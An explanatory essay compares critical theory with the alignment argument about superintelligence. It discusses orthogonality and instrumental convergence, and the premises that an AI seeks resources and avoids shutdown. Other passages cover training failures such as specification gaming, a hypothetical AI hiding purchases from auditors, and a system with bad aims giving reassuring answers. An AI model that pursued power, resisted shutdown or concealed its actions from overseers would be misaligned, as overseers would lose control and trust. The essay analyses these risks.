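# Contemporary critical theory of AI and the risk of misaligned superintelligence

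## What is critical theory, and what is the argument about superintelligence?

Critical theory is social theory that explains a society in order to change it. It began in the 1930s among a group of Marxist philosophers and social scientists in Frankfurt. Their successors have applied it to fascism, mass entertainment, law, the family and, more recently, machine learning and chatbots. Their main concern with AI is social power: who owns the systems, whose work goes into them, and how they affect the people who live with them.

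A second group of writers on AI, most of them analytic philosophers and computer scientists, works on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend, or aims that are good. Their greatest fear is that a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual tasks, might pursue aims that nobody wanted, and that people might be unable to stop it.

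### Critical theory from Horkheimer to Jaeggi

In the narrow sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023), critical theory refers to the Frankfurt School, several generations of thinkers in the Western Marxist tradition, beginning at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. The wide sense includes feminist, critical race, queer and postcolonial theory, and some people extend it to French post-structuralists such as Michel Foucault. It also includes Marxist theorists of technology with no connection to Frankfurt, since they share the aim of explaining domination so that people can end it. Even within the Frankfurt School, members disagreed about method, and they still disagree about which of their predecessors went wrong.

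Max Horkheimer, who became director of the Institute in 1930, wanted to join philosophy with psychology, economics and the study of culture. Marx had expected the workers of advanced capitalist countries to overthrow capitalism, but in Germany, amid economic crisis and mass unemployment, many of them turned to fascism instead. Marxist economics alone could not account for this, so the Institute's members drew on Sigmund Freud to explain why people submit to authority, and on the sociologist Max Weber to explain the spread of bureaucratic calculation. Most of the members were Jewish, and after the Nazis closed the Institute they continued their work in exile, mainly in the United States.

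Horkheimer named the tradition in *Traditionelle und kritische Theorie* (1937), an essay in the Institute's journal. He used "traditional theory" to mean ordinary scientific theory, in which most propositions follow from a few basic ones and researchers compare the consequences with the facts. He wrote that historians reason this way too (*Traditional and Critical Theory*, the 1972 English translation). Given circumstances a, b, c and d, they expect event q; without d, they expect r.

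Horkheimer accepted that this kind of theory could be true and useful, and he wanted people to develop it as fully as possible, since any future society will have to cope with nature too. But he complained that specialists take for granted both the facts in front of them and their own place in the division of labour. He argued that human work has shaped both the towns and fields people see and the way they have learned to see them. The success of a theory also depends on society. The Copernican system was simpler than the old astronomy, but that does not explain why it attracted little notice in the sixteenth century and became a revolutionary force in the seventeenth. Horkheimer attributed the change to the wider rise of mechanistic thinking.

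Critical theory studies society itself. Critical theorists do not accept the existing order's definitions of words like "useful" and "productive", and they regard class and the division of labour as arrangements that people made and could choose to change. Horkheimer argued that under capitalism people come to see their joint activity, including its wars and crises, as a force of nature beyond anyone's control, even though it consists only of their own actions.

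Horkheimer knew that his position was hard to confirm. A physicist can test a hypothesis, but for someone who opposes a whole social order, political victory or defeat is only a vague analogue of confirmation. Nor could he rely on the judgement of the working class, since he thought its situation did not guarantee correct knowledge. This left open what standard a critical theorist could use to call one society more reasonable than another, and much of the school's later history consists of attempts to answer that question.

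For a time the answer seemed further away. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, written in exile between 1939 and 1944, Horkheimer and Theodor W. Adorno traced the problem back beyond capitalism to the earliest human efforts to master nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno* describes their reading of the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus is the model of the modern individual. He has his men tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and survive, while the rowers, whose ears are plugged, hear nothing. Mastery requires him to give up his freedom of movement and deprives the labourers of the experience altogether. In the same book, Horkheimer and Adorno also attack what they called the culture industry, meaning culture made by industrial methods as a standardised commodity.

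Jürgen Habermas, once Adorno's assistant and later the leading figure of the second generation of critical theorists, thought that the argument of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* undermined itself. If all reasoning serves domination, so does the book's own reasoning, and the book has no standard left by which to condemn anything. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) he looked for that standard in ordinary conversation. People who try to convince one another, and not merely to get a result, must be ready to defend their claims with reasons. From this he concluded that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in rational discussion. He accepted that markets and state administrations coordinate people through money and power, without much discussion, but he objected when money and power took over the parts of life that depend on people reaching an understanding, such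 as upbringing and public debate. Habermas died in March 2026 at the age of 96 (Pensky 2026, *Jürgen Habermas*, a review of a book about him).

Axel Honneth, who directed the Institute from 2001 to 2018, finds this starting point too narrow because people suffer from disrespect before they argue about norms. He treats that suffering as evidence that people need recognition, meaning that others acknowledge their needs, rights and worth. Rahel Jaeggi, a younger philosopher, criticises whole forms of life by asking whether the people in them can learn from the crises their own practices produce. Unlike Marx, neither relies on one class to bring about the change.

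### The critic's tools

Immanent critique means judging a society by its own standards. Horkheimer's example is the defence of capitalism in terms of free exchange, free competition and a harmony of interests. He wrote that these ideas, taken seriously and followed to their conclusion, contradict the order they are used to defend. The standard may also be implicit in what people do, even if they don't profess it, as Habermas found the demand for reasons implicit in conversation. A critic who holds an AI company to its promise to benefit everyone is using the same method.

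Ideology critique deals with beliefs. On one influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Raymond Geuss and Jaeggi, an ideological belief is false or distorted, helps sustain relations of domination, and arises from those relations in a way that believers cannot easily see. People can hold such beliefs sincerely and against their own interests. Habermas, for example, worried about technocracy, in which questions about how people want to live are treated as technical problems with narrow solutions. A belief, particularly a prediction, may serve the powerful and still be true, so showing whom it benefits is not enough to show that it is false.

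Reification means treating relations between people as if they were things with powers of their own. Someone who says that "the market" closed a factory, for example, leaves out the owners who closed it. Georg Lukács, a Hungarian Marxist, put the idea at the centre of social theory in a 1923 essay. He started from Marx's observation that in a market, relations between people who produce for one another look like relations between their products. He then drew on Weber's account of bureaucracy to argue that the same habit spreads through all of capitalist life, until people judge even their own personalities by their market value.

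Instrumental reason is reasoning that finds efficient means to given ends without judging the ends. Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, called it subjective reason. He contrasted it with an older idea, objective reason, which philosophers from Plato to the German idealists had located in the world itself and used to judge people's aims as well as their methods. He accepted that calculation is part of reason, but he was alarmed that educated people had come to think it was all of reason, so that a preference for justice over oppression sounded to them no more rational than a preference for red over blue. If powerful groups then find it useful to abolish majority rule, their opponents can appeal to a competing interest but cannot object on rational grounds. It is unclear whether anyone can revive objective reason. Horkheimer conceded that the old ideas of a greatest good and a human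 destiny now sound mythological, and his diagnosis offers no replacement.

### The argument about superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two of the argument's main premises, and others have since analyzed and reformulated it. The following is an outline of the argument.

1. People may build AI systems that pursue goals in the world and are better at it than people are.
2. How capable a system is does not settle what its goals are (orthogonality).
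3. Most goals that such a system could have would give it reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown (instrumental convergence).
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goals that its makers want, and the makers may not notice the failure before they put the system to use.
5. Therefore people could lose control of such systems, and lose it for good.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six premises, with a deadline of 2070. One concerns the incentives to build such systems, and another is that disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply, and his overall estimate in 2021 was about 5 per cent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives two conditions for the systems themselves. Some must pursue goals consistently over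 long periods, and some must know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

Orthogonality is a conceptual premise, to be settled by thinking about what intelligence and goals are. The core of instrumental convergence is also conceptual, since it concerns what an agent would have reason to do, but whether real AI systems behave like such agents can only be settled by observation. The premises about capability and training are empirical. The step to the conclusion also relies on an empirical assumption, that people who noticed the problem might not be able to fix it in time.

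In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to Horkheimer's subjective reason. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligence could in principle have counting the grains of sand on one island as its only final goal. Bostrom draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but he does not depend on it. Even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being who grasped them would have to act on, a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever it takes to grasp them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational and still plan faultlessly.

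Critics reply that no known mind is like this. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 Quanta Magazine column, argues from psychology that human intelligence develops together with goals, a sense of self and a social setting, so an AI system's goals would probably have to develop through an upbringing of its own. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a similar objection to Bostrom's best-known illustration, in which a system told to maximise paperclip production turns the whole Earth into paperclips. It argues that such stories are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

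This objection does not refute the thesis. Bostrom says in a footnote that he is talking about logical possibility, not about how easy it would be to give a superintelligence one goal or another, and we cannot determine which minds are possible from the ones that happen to exist. The objection may well be right as a forecast about the systems engineers will build. But it is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody chose the goals that grow out of a system's training and surroundings, and such unchosen goals are the danger described in the premise about training.

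Instrumental convergence concerns the intermediate goals an agent would pursue to reach its final goal. Bostrom lists five that help with nearly any final goal: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips can keep using more resources to check that there really are 32, so long as it has nothing better to do with them. People often leave out Bostrom's qualification that an agent among rivals of similar strength may lose more than it gains by expanding.

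Tarsney makes the idea precise in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He represents ignorance about an agent's goals with a random utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. The random draw favours no outcome over another and excludes no assignment of values in advance. Roughly, an instrumental goal is convergent if an agent that has goals drawn in this way and maximises expected utility is more likely than not to pursue it.

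Suppose an agent with random goals must choose between two doors, one that leaves outcomes A and B open and one that leads only to C. Leaving ties aside, each outcome is the agent's favourite with probability 1/3, so two such agents in three do better at the first door. Shutdown is like the door to C, because it leaves the agent nothing further to choose. But if one door leads only to A and the other only to B, the odds are even and the method can't predict which door the agent will choose. Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but he also proves that options often can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. Convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents the argument is about.

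Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usual defences of convergence still fall well short. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent will not necessarily pursue it, let alone pursue it until humanity has none. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The argument therefore works only if AI systems lack concerns like these that are strong enough to stop them from seeking such power, and only the premise about training can support that claim.

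Training does go wrong. Sometimes engineers reward a stand-in for what they want. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Sometimes a system does well in training but has learned a different goal. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys hoarded keys and ignored chests when it reached a place with plenty of keys. Thorstad accepts these cases but points out that many of the systems were very simple, whereas a language model understands what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused for the right moral reasons.

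The exchange is good evidence that the model can identify what people would object to. It is much weaker evidence of what a system would do with real power, because a system with bad aims would have every reason to give the same answer. This doesn't undermine Thorstad's strongest point, which is that no known failure shows indifference on anything near the scale the argument requires.

GPT-4o is also an old model. In December 2026, the leading AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they have proved famous conjectures in mathematics. The premise about capability was speculation when Bostrom published his two theses in 2012, but there is now evidence for it.

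### A relation of power or an agent with aims

A critical theorist sees an AI system as a social relation of power, in which some people supply the labour and data while others own the result and can use it to direct, rank or replace those who supplied them. The theorist is therefore as suspicious of talk about what "the AI" decided as of talk about what the market did to the factory. An alignment researcher sees the same system as an agent with aims. Tarsney describes an artificial agent, very roughly and without mentioning owners, as a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals.

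Suppose a company lets an AI system run its purchasing, and the system begins to hide some transactions from the auditors. A critical theorist asks who set the system's targets, who gains from them and who had no say. An alignment researcher asks what the system is trying to achieve and what it would do with a larger budget. If the managers wanted the concealment, an inquiry into the system's aims leads back to theirs. If nobody wanted it and nobody profits from it, the interests of the company's owners will not explain it. On the view that AI is a relation of power, some people always hold that power over others, however well they hide it. This view leaves out the possibility that AI is an agent and that no human may end up holding the power.

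## Do critical theorists really ignore superintelligence?

The complaint that critical theorists ignore superintelligence covers three different cases. Some theorists write nothing about it. Some dismiss it in passing, usually by remarking that chatbots only predict the next word. Others write about it at length but discuss only who pays the people who talk about it, what those people gain, and which other problems they push aside. None of these theorists answers the argument that AI systems might acquire unwanted goals and pursue them at people's expense. But a theorist who has never considered the subject differs from one who has considered it and thinks it a distraction, so a single explanation is unlikely to fit both.

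Criticism of how people talk about superintelligence is the hardest kind to call neglect. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, for instance, traces the story of a coming superintelligence to "particular corridors of power" and points out that those warning most loudly are building the systems they warn against. A critic can conclude from this that companies exploit the fear without refuting Bostrom's arguments, but would have to refute them to conclude that the fear is groundless. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, are a borderline case. They take long-term risks seriously but disagree about priorities, objecting that superintelligence gets outsized attention while highly capable models already need governing.

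### An older silence about technology

Critical theorists' silence about superintelligence might be a small part of a broader neglect of technology. Delanty and Harris (2021), in *Critical theory and the question of technology*, argue that critical theorists after the first generation largely ignored technology of any kind. The two main exceptions they allow are Hartmut Rosa, who includes technology in his theory of how modern life speeds up, though it is not his main subject, and Andrew Feenberg, who has written about it for decades.

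The founders of critical theory wrote a lot about technology. Walter Benjamin hoped that photography and film would free art from tradition, while Adorno expected the entertainment business to take them over. Herbert Marcuse argued in 1941 that technology can promote authoritarian rule, and that people who adjust to its standards of efficiency lose the habit of criticism. But even he rarely discussed particular machines, beyond passing references to things like the car and the television.

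Marcuse had hoped that a freer society would develop a new science and a new technology. Habermas took critical theory in a different direction. He replied in a 1968 essay that technology belongs to the kind of action in which people control nature and ask only what works. He thought it more or less neutral within those limits, but objected when governments treated political questions as technical ones. Delanty and Harris find this contradictory, because it places technology outside social life yet allows it to dominate people. They also think it is out of date, because Habermas separated communication from technology and people now communicate through WhatsApp and Skype. Honneth left technology out as well, although it is hard to describe how people recognise one another today without mentioning the devices they use to do so.

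This older gap partly explains the newer one. A theorist who thinks of technology as a neutral tool doesn't consider machines with aims of their own, and has little reason to read about them. But this doesn't explain any neglect of superintelligence by Marxists who study automation, since they never stopped writing about machines.

Closing the older gap would also do little to close the newer one. Delanty and Harris want critical theorists to study how technology, science and capitalism depend on one another, how digital life affects people's capacity for critical thought, and how online profiles reduce a person to a set of scores. They discuss surveillance, Tinder and Netflix, but never AI. Someone could add AI to their programme and carry out all of it without needing to ask what an AI system might do that nobody, including its owners, wanted.

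### What the Frankfurt School has said about AI

The silence about AI in general is fairly easy to document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on critical theory dates from December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, and does not discuss AI. Its long final part covers current work on gender, race and colonialism, on economic, ecological and political crises, and on resistance, from civil disobedience to sabotage. The entry does quote a line from *Dialectic of Enlightenment* about thought that imitates the machine it has made, "so that it can finally be replaced by the machine", but the subject there is instrumental reason.

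The same entry suggests an innocent explanation, which is that the Frankfurt School has come late to many subjects. In 1985 the philosopher Nancy Fraser was already complaining that Habermas had failed to theorise the feminist movement. The school's members had little to say about racism or colonialism until recently, apart from the founders' studies of antisemitism, and most have only just begun to write about climate change. For some decades they largely dropped even the analysis of economic crises, once a speciality of Marxists. Given this record, the absence of AI in 2023 is unremarkable and no sign of hostility to it. An encyclopedia is also better at recording what a field has settled on than what its younger members are drafting.

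Three years later, Schubert (2026), in *Kritische Theorie und künstliche Intelligenz*, still found the circle around critical theory "erstaunlich still" (astonishingly quiet) about AI. He would have expected someone to bring *Dialectic of Enlightenment* up to date. He named two writers in that circle who mention AI, Daniel Martin Feige and Günther Mensching, and found only familiar arguments in both.

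*Critical theory of AI* (Lindgren, 2024) applies old and new social theories to AI, and library catalogues list surveillance, algorithmic control, and sexist and racist bias among its concerns. Catalogue descriptions are a poor guide to a whole book, but they show which problems the publisher expected its readers to look for. In *What is AI criticism for?*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan complains that too many critics are still absorbed in their disgust at chatbots. He wants them to look instead at the economic system behind the chatbots and at "what that system will produce next", by which he means more manipulative commercial products. So even a critic who asks his colleagues to look ahead may not be thinking about superintelligence. Carrigan published the piece with a note that he was no longer sure he agreed with it.

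### The evidence from left-wing magazines

A broader version of the charge is aimed at the whole political left. *The left is missing out on AI*, a 2026 essay in Transformer, opens with a claim by Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. The essay's main evidence is a set of short quotations from four American magazines. The Nation's writer compares what AI knows to what a calculator knows. According to The New Republic, chatbots simply predict the next word and cannot think or understand. The New York Review of Books describes them as plagiarists that rearrange fragments of older text, and the writers at n+1 credit them with "unrivaled pattern-processing power" but no judgement or intelligence.

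These are good examples of dismissal in passing. The writers treat a description of how a system works as a limit on what it can do. Transformer compares this to an old argument against climate science, that carbon dioxide is too scarce to matter because it makes up only 0.04 per cent of the atmosphere. That argument ignores how the molecule absorbs infrared radiation. In autumn 2025, the n+1 writers also wrote that improvement was already slowing and would stall, but three much stronger models came out within weeks.

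The essay is weak evidence about scholars, though. Four quotations chosen because they agree don't show how often these magazines print such things, or whether they have also printed the opposite. The comparison with the right has the same flaw, since it relies on single favourable lines from Commentary and American Affairs and on general praise for The New Atlantis. Critical theorists also argue mostly in journals and academic books rather than magazines. The essay's section on universities draws on Emily Bender, a computational linguist, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter. None of them is a critical theorist. Bender's best-known claim, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning, comes from her work in linguistics, not from critical theory.

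According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers who expected rapid progress tended to move to companies, partly because they needed the computing power, so those who stayed in universities were on average more sceptical. People who trust professors and distrust companies therefore hear mostly from sceptics. This could apply to critical theorists, such as a philosopher in Frankfurt who learns about AI from colleagues in other departments, though nobody has shown that they form their views this way.

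### Counting papers and co-authors

Counts would be better evidence than quotations, and two are relevant here, though neither measures this directly. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far AI safety and AI ethics research have separated. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. About 45 per cent of these contained only safety terms, 46 per cent contained only ethics terms, and 9.5 per cent contained both.

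They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and linked those who had written together. By their count, 83.1 per cent of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Given the sizes of the two groups, that share would have been about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

The divide is real, but 83.1 per cent probably overstates it. More than half of the authors in the network, 2,328 people, had used terms from both lists, but the calculation seems not to treat them as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' stayed within their own field. For every link across the divide, that gives about 2.8 links among safety researchers and 2.1 among ethics researchers. So 4.9 of every 5.9 links are within a field, which is 83.1 per cent.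 That total includes no links for a third group, so the mixed authors must have been left out or assigned to one side.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that a few people connect the two fields also needs care. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the fields. Path lengths are better evidence of separation. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled.

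AI ethics, which at these conferences mostly means research on fairness, accountability and transparency, is not the same as critical theory. The sample would include a paper that tests a hiring algorithm for bias, but it contains no journals, so it would miss an article on Honneth in a philosophy journal. Roytburg and Miller write that AI ethics draws on critical theory, but for this they cite an article about Foucault, who belongs to critical theory only in its widest sense. Two groups can also read each other's work closely without writing papers together, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship measures collaboration, not influence.

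Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed what academics have published on existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". After removing duplicates and irrelevant items from the 233 results, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found little in these papers about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies, the subjects a critical theorist would ask about first.

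That could mean that critical theorists stayed out of the debate, or that the people in it ignored them. Umbau's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* makes the second complaint, arguing that the drafters of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development ignored a long tradition of critique and much feminist scholarship. The review doesn't show which is true. Bareis and colleagues excluded articles that mention existential risk only briefly, so they would have missed any dismissal made in passing. They also excluded everything not in English, which leaves out much of what German critical theorists write.

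### How much neglect there is

There are exceptions. The Marxist book *Inhuman Power* and the journalists Tomasz Konicz and Garrison Lovely take the prospect of far more capable AI seriously. An essay in Naked Punch discusses alignment directly, objecting that the AI company Anthropic disregarded a century of scholarship on constitutions when it wrote a "constitution" for its models.

The evidence supports the charge that the Frankfurt School, in the narrow sense, has been silent about superintelligence, but as part of a wider silence about AI. Writers in and around critical theory in the wide sense do mention superintelligence, often to dismiss it or to ask who profits from the fear. They seem rarely to respond to the premises about goals, power and training, but this is uncertain because neither count was designed to look for such responses. A better test would be to search journals where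 critical theorists publish, such as *Constellations* and *Thesis Eleven*, for articles that discuss orthogonality or instrumental convergence and say what is wrong with them.

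## Is artificial intelligence a copy of how people divide their work?

Marxist theorists of automation have given AI far more attention than the Frankfurt School has. Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University in Venice, published the most detailed theory in *The Eye of the Master* (2023). *Unlearning Machines*, a review of the book in New Left Review, calls it probably the most sophisticated attempt so far at a critical theory of AI. Its core is the labour theory of automation, which holds that the design of machines comes from an existing division of labour, not from science applied from outside. Pasquinelli restated the theory in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies* (2024), writing that a machine's design grows out of the way people already cooperate, including how they move, which tools they use and how they relate to one another.

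According to this theory, a chatbot is less an artificial mind than a record of how large numbers of people work together. Its abilities would therefore come from people, and Pasquinelli thinks AI will always depend on them. He has good evidence for his history of pins and logarithms, but much less for his conclusions about the limits of AI.

### Logarithms made like pins

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory, in which one worker draws out the wire, another sharpens it, and others make and attach the heads. He counted the invention of machines among the benefits of dividing work. Someone who does one simple task all day is likely to think of a better tool for it, and a better tool is often the first step towards a machine.

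In 1791 Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer, became head of the national survey. The revolutionary government wanted new tables of trigonometric functions and logarithms, which let people multiply large numbers by adding, to go with the metric system. It asked him to make the tables the greatest monument to calculation ever conceived. De Prony realised that he would not live to finish them using existing methods. In a speech of 1824, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled finding Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* in a second-hand shop, opening it at the chapter on pins and deciding to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

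De Prony set up three groups. Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators used these to work out the starting numbers and wrote them along the top of each sheet. Seventy or eighty others filled in the ninety-nine lines below, which required only adding, subtracting and writing legibly. They each did 900 to 1,000 sums a day. Some were hairdressers who had lost their work in the Revolution, according to History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers*. The workshop did every calculation twice, and in less than two years it produced about 2.3 million numbers, at most 1 per cent of them directly from formulas. De Prony noticed that the people he considered least intelligent made the fewest mistakes.

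The method of differences made this possible. The English mathematician Charles Babbage used a table of square numbers to explain it in his 1832 treatise *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*.

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

The first difference is the gap between one square and the next, such as 4 − 1 = 3, 9 − 4 = 5 and 16 − 9 = 7. The gap grows by 2 each time because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, so anyone who has the top row can continue the table forever without multiplying. Adding 3 to 1 gives the next square, 4, and adding 2 to 3 gives the next gap, 5. The row after that is 4 + 5 = 9 and 5 + 2 = 7, and the following square is 9 + 7 = 16.

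Logarithms are harder because no column of differences is exactly constant. But if you take differences several times, the last column barely changes within a short stretch of the table. So the experienced calculators had to supply new starting numbers for every sheet.

Babbage then asked his readers to imagine three clocks, A, B and C, each of which strikes the number its hand points to when someone pulls its string. Each stroke of C moves B's hand forward by one, and each stroke of B moves A's hand forward by one. A starts at 1, B at 3 and C at 2, and someone pulls the strings in that order. A strikes 1, B strikes 3 and moves A to 4, and C strikes 2 and moves B to 5. In the following rounds A strikes 4, 9 and 16. These are the square numbers, produced without anyone involved needing to know what a square is. Babbage's Difference Engine worked on this principle, and he expected such an engine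 to replace everyone in de Prony's largest group.

### From Babbage's wage bill to the neural network

Babbage thought Smith had missed the main reason divided labour is cheap. An employer who splits up a job can buy exactly the skill each part needs. A worker who does the whole job has to be good enough for the hardest part, so the employer pays for that skill during the easy parts too.

Babbage calculated how much dividing the work saved in making English pins. Ten people made a pound of pins with a little over seven and a half hours of combined labour, and earned about 13 pence for it. More than half of that time went on fixing the heads, which women did for 15 pence a day. The man who whitened the pins earned 72 pence a day. If he had made the whole pound himself in the same time, his wages would have been about 46 pence, roughly three and a half times as much (Babbage's figure was three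 and three-quarters). Babbage applied the same reasoning to mental work, where it is a waste to pay an accomplished mathematician to add.

Pasquinelli treats these two ideas as halves of one theory. An employer who divides the work gets both a plan for a machine and a way to measure what each worker is worth.

Marx took much of this from Babbage but looked at it from the workers' side. He wrote that the division of labour makes people's operations more and more mechanical, until a mechanism can take their place. In *Capital* he described everyone who cooperates in production as a single "collective worker". William Thompson, an earlier socialist, had argued in 1824 that even lowly work involves knowledge, and that machines take over this knowledge and employers then use it against the workers who had it. New Left Review credits Pasquinelli with tracing Marx's early remarks on knowledge and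 machinery back to Thompson.

An assembly line resembles a list of instructions, and most early AI researchers wrote their programs as lists of instructions. Such lists work badly for complicated activities. In *The Labor Theory of AI* (2025), a review of Pasquinelli's book for the New York Review of Books, the technology writer Ben Tarnoff points out that he could write down directions from his house to yours, but not how to drive. Neural networks avoid this problem by using a very large number of adjustable settings, which training changes little by little until the program's output fits the examples.

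Pasquinelli argues that the neural network comes from the measurement of workers as well as the study of the brain. Frank Rosenblatt, the American psychologist who built the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, took some of its mathematics from psychometrics, the statistics behind IQ tests. In *The Automation of General Intelligence* (2023), the last chapter of his book, Pasquinelli describes today's large models as the nearest thing yet to a machine that contains a society's general knowledge. He calls machine learning "the automation of automation". Engineers used to study one trade at a time, break it into steps and build a machine to carry them out. Now a single training process can learn the pattern of translation, driving or almost anything else from examples.

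### "Vectors for Workers"

Pasquinelli widened the theory in *Vectors for Workers* (2025), a prize lecture he gave in London that November. He sorts theories of automation into four kinds and matches each to something in present-day AI.

| Kind of theory | What drives automation | Example | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | Social conflict, above all workers' resistance | Employers bring in machines to defeat strikes | People who do tiny online tasks for pay |
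| Labour | The way people divide up a job | De Prony's workshop and Babbage's engine | Models that imitate patterns of cooperation |
| Metric | The measurement of work | The factory clock | Mathematics from mental testing |
| Value | The pursuit of profit | Mill owners preferred steam to water power because it suited factory discipline | Collective knowledge as a company's capital |

He wants to combine them. Employers seeking more profit divide work more finely. This creates grades of skill, which managers have to measure, and workers may resist all of it.

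Pasquinelli says in the lecture that AI automates the principle of automation itself, and that it seems to automate the crisis of automation too. The crisis he means is model collapse, in which generative models get worse because developers train them on the output of earlier models. People post chatbot text on the web, developers collect it for the next model, and the language loses variety. People's work and lives also keep changing, so developers need new human material to keep up. Pasquinelli concludes that automation of any kind, including AI, is "never autonomous".

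Pasquinelli compares this to Marx's formula for the rate of profit, p = s / (c + v), where c is the employer's spending on machinery and materials, v is wages, and s is surplus value, the value workers produce beyond their own wages. In Marx's theory, only human labour creates surplus value. If c, v and s are all 50, the rate of profit is 50 per cent. If the employer then replaces workers with machines until c is 80 and v and s are both 20, the rate falls to 20 per cent. Pasquinelli reads this as a cycle rather than a permanent decline, since displaced workers may find new jobs that machines have created. But he sees a similar pattern in AI, which crowds out the human writing it depends on.

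The lecture does not mention superintelligence, and Pasquinelli calls the debate about whether AI is truly intelligent trite. Still, his argument is hard to reconcile with superintelligence. A superintelligence would far exceed people, but in his account an AI system has only what it took from them. A superintelligence that escaped human control would also have to function without people's cooperation, while in his account AI decays unless it keeps taking more from them. Jacobin's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem in the Age of AI* (2026) says more bluntly that AI is "still wholly dependent on human labor to function". The New Left Review essay tells readers to forget the apocalyptic scenarios of artificial general intelligence, which it treats as a distraction from a disaster already under way.

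### Did the design come from labour?

Babbage's recollections don't fit the labour theory perfectly. In his memoir, republished by Standard Ebooks, he traced the idea of the engine to an evening in Cambridge around 1812, when he was half asleep over a table of logarithms and told a friend that machinery might calculate all these tables. He doesn't mention pin-making or de Prony in this story. *Automatic Computation*, an essay on Babbage's methods, emphasises a different motive, his wish to get rid of the errors that people made when they calculated, typeset and checked tables by hand.

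In de Prony's workshop, too, mathematics came before the division of labour. He had been teaching the method of differences at the École Polytechnique, and he suspected that this had prepared him for his idea. Seventy people could do the work by adding, but only because a few others had found formulas that reduced it to addition. The historian of science Lorraine Daston argues, in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, that the seven or eight people in the middle tier deserve the most attention, since they broke the formulas into steps and so created the algorithms. Babbage thought workmen were good at improving single tools, but that combining the tools into a machine required mechanical drawing and a wide knowledge of machinery. Both labour and science shaped these designs, and Pasquinelli gives science too little credit.

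Tarnoff makes a different objection, that computing grew out of war. Babbage never completed his engine, and the British government withdrew its support in 1842. A century later, the people who built working computers wanted to break codes, aim artillery and do the mathematics for the hydrogen bomb. The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's network, hoping it would recognise enemy ships. Pasquinelli admits in a footnote that armies played a part, but leaves them out of his theory and adds that some scholars think war only speeds up technologies that already exist.

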